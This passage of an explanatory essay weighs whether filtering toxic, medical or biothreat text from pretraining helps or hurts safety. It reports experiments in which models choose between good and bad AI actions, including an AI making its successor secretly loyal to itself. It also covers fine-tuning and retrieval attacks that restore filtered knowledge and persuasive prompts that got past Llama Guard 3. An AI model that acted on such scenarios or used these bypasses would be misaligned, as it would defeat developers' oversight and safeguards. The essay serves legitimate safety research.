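Moderation requires even finer distinctions, such as telling text that attacks Muslims from a news report about such an attack. Training on examples seems to help. The filtered medical models struggled with distinctions within medicine, and models trained on C4 with Longpre's strictest filter made more mistakes in recognising toxicity.

### Filters leave many examples behind

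Filtering also removes less than the argument assumes. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of their web documents as medical, but about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical word, so most of the documents that passed the filter still had some.

The model learned a good deal from those scattered words. Rathi and Radford found that an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained on filtered documents. It needed about a seven-thousandth to match the largest one trained on text with its medical words replaced. They also point to GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

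Most toxicity filters remove whole documents, so they probably leave some insults in news reports, novels and quarrels. This weakens the argument, because a model trained on the filtered text has probably still read many of the words it needs to recognise abuse, and the filter hasn't removed its ability to write abuse.

### Bad examples and good ones

The best evidence for keeping harmful text comes from models that were trained on more of it and behaved better after post-training. Examples include the models in the 4chan experiment and the model that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

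Examples of good behaviour helped much more. The researchers had a chat model write 4,174 questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of them bad. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For each question based on an article, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

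The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering improved the base model's choices, contrary to what the argument implies. Adding good examples improved them far more, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples made bad choices more common only on the article questions. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

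The researchers also added the good documents to the filtered corpus, and the resulting model did about as well as the one trained on them alongside ordinary web text. So once a model had good examples, natural discussion of bad AI seemed to make little difference. But the good documents also explain why the AI rejected the bad option, so a model trained on them learns what misbehaviour is without seeing stories in which it succeeds.

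Good examples made up only about 1% of the training text and lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Adding them just in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to restart pretraining.

This experiment measures which of two options a model tends to choose, not whether it recognises misbehaviour in someone else's text or could carry out a deception. It also concerns the conduct of AI systems, so we can't assume that the same approach would make a model less abusive. The nearest equivalent for toxicity would be text in which people respond calmly to abuse, similar to the refusals and moral lessons that Maini's team added to its corpus.

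### Removing knowledge of biological threats

The argument that safe behaviour requires knowledge of harmful content is weakest for dangerous technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* starts from the idea that a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses a request. This kind of safety comes from inability, so it doesn't require the model to recognise harm or have good intentions.

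The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A second version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. They then tested the models on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, though the questions are fairly harmless.

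The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better than chance on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can often guess from the form of the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test, so the team removed questions that were easy to guess. The filtered models' scores on general tests hardly changed.

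The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text like what they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Maini's experiment with mathematics training showed that refusals are similarly fragile.

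The team admits that 10,000 steps isn't a lot of training. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The team thinks good data may be the main obstacle, since its dataset of dangerous-biology papers and test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering was a poor defence against an attacker who already had the information. The researchers gave the models passages containing the answers to 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking protected against this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passages.

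These results don't show whether filtering makes a model worse at refusing, because the team gave its models no instruction training and tested only their knowledge. They also don't show whether the filtered models could recognise a dangerous question. A filtered model might try to help a terrorist but get the biology wrong.

### Why abuse differs from dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the argument that safe behaviour requires knowledge of harmful content holds for tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not for precise knowledge. A method for making a virus more dangerous appears in relatively few documents and is useless if the details are wrong. A model can write abuse from ordinary words without such details, so removing the most toxic pages leaves most of that ability in place.

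The team found some support for this when it tested models released by Maini's team. The models trained on filtered text weren't consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than those trained on unfiltered text, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. But these models are much smaller than the team's own, and Maini's filter covered many kinds of harm at once. Nobody seems to have filtered biological threats and hate speech from the same corpus and compared the results, so the distinction remains a reasonable guess.

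Toxic text also differs from biological weapons content in how a model can recognise it. A developer may be content for a model to refuse the whole subject of biological weapons, which it can do by spotting unfamiliar terms. Refusing to discuss every group that people abuse would itself be a failure, because users also write about their families, religions and history. The model has to judge how a text treats people, which it often can't do from vocabulary alone.

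Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, while the refusal direction stays much the same. If this also holds for hate speech, a model could learn to refuse from examples of any kind of harm but would still need to learn separately to recognise hate speech. A filter for biological threats might then remove little that a model needs for safe behaviour, while a filter for hate could remove some of what a moderation tool relies on.

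Some mistakes also do more harm than others. One correct answer about a pathogen might help cause a disaster, so filtering may be worthwhile even if it removes some harmless biology text. A single insult from a chatbot usually does much less damage, and a developer can reduce insults in other ways. A filter that makes a moderation tool miss thousands of threats could easily do more harm than the insults it prevents.

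Even for technical knowledge, the answer depends on who uses the model. A vaccine researcher may need the same knowledge of virology as someone planning an attack. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. The company could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the removed text, instead of starting from scratch.

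### What a developer can restore later

The argument also assumes that a model must get its knowledge of harm from pretraining, but post-training can supply some of it. Refusal training worked on Rathi and Radford's filtered model, and labelled examples closed most of the gap between BERT models in the hate-speech experiments. A few thousand examples may not replace everything a model learns about abuse from years of online arguments, particularly for insults that the labels don't cover.

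Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, can also supply facts. The filtered biology models made good use of the passages they received, and example posts helped Llama with extremist slang in de Kock's experiment. A moderation tool could look up current slang the same way, without retraining the model. However, if the model takes a coded word in its ordinary sense, the tool may never look it up.

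A developer can also use a separate model to recognise abuse. A small classifier trained on plenty of abusive text could check the prompts and replies of a chatbot trained on much less of it. The classifier doesn't generate text for users, so its knowledge of abuse carries little risk.

Existing classifiers aren't reliable enough to be the only safeguard against harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with a detector that reads the chat model's activations. They tested both on harmful requests that had got past the chat model, including requests reworded to be persuasive. Llama Guard 3 caught none of the persuasive requests that had got past Llama 2, 7% of those that had got past Llama 3 and 18% of those that had got past Qwen2. The activation-based detector caught 42%, 65% and 75%, respectively.

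The internal detector needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set up, but it was worse than Llama Guard 3 on some other attacks. It also depends on the chat model's ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which filtering might weaken. A developer who filters heavily may therefore do better with a separate classifier, while one who keeps harmful text may get a detector from the chat model itself with little extra work.

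These additions protect a service the developer runs. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the classifier and the lookup tool, and can undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Knowledge filtered out of the training data is harder to restore, which is why *Deep Ignorance* recommends filtering mainly for downloadable models. Filtering out abusive text protects these models less, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it on a few toxic posts, which are easy to find.
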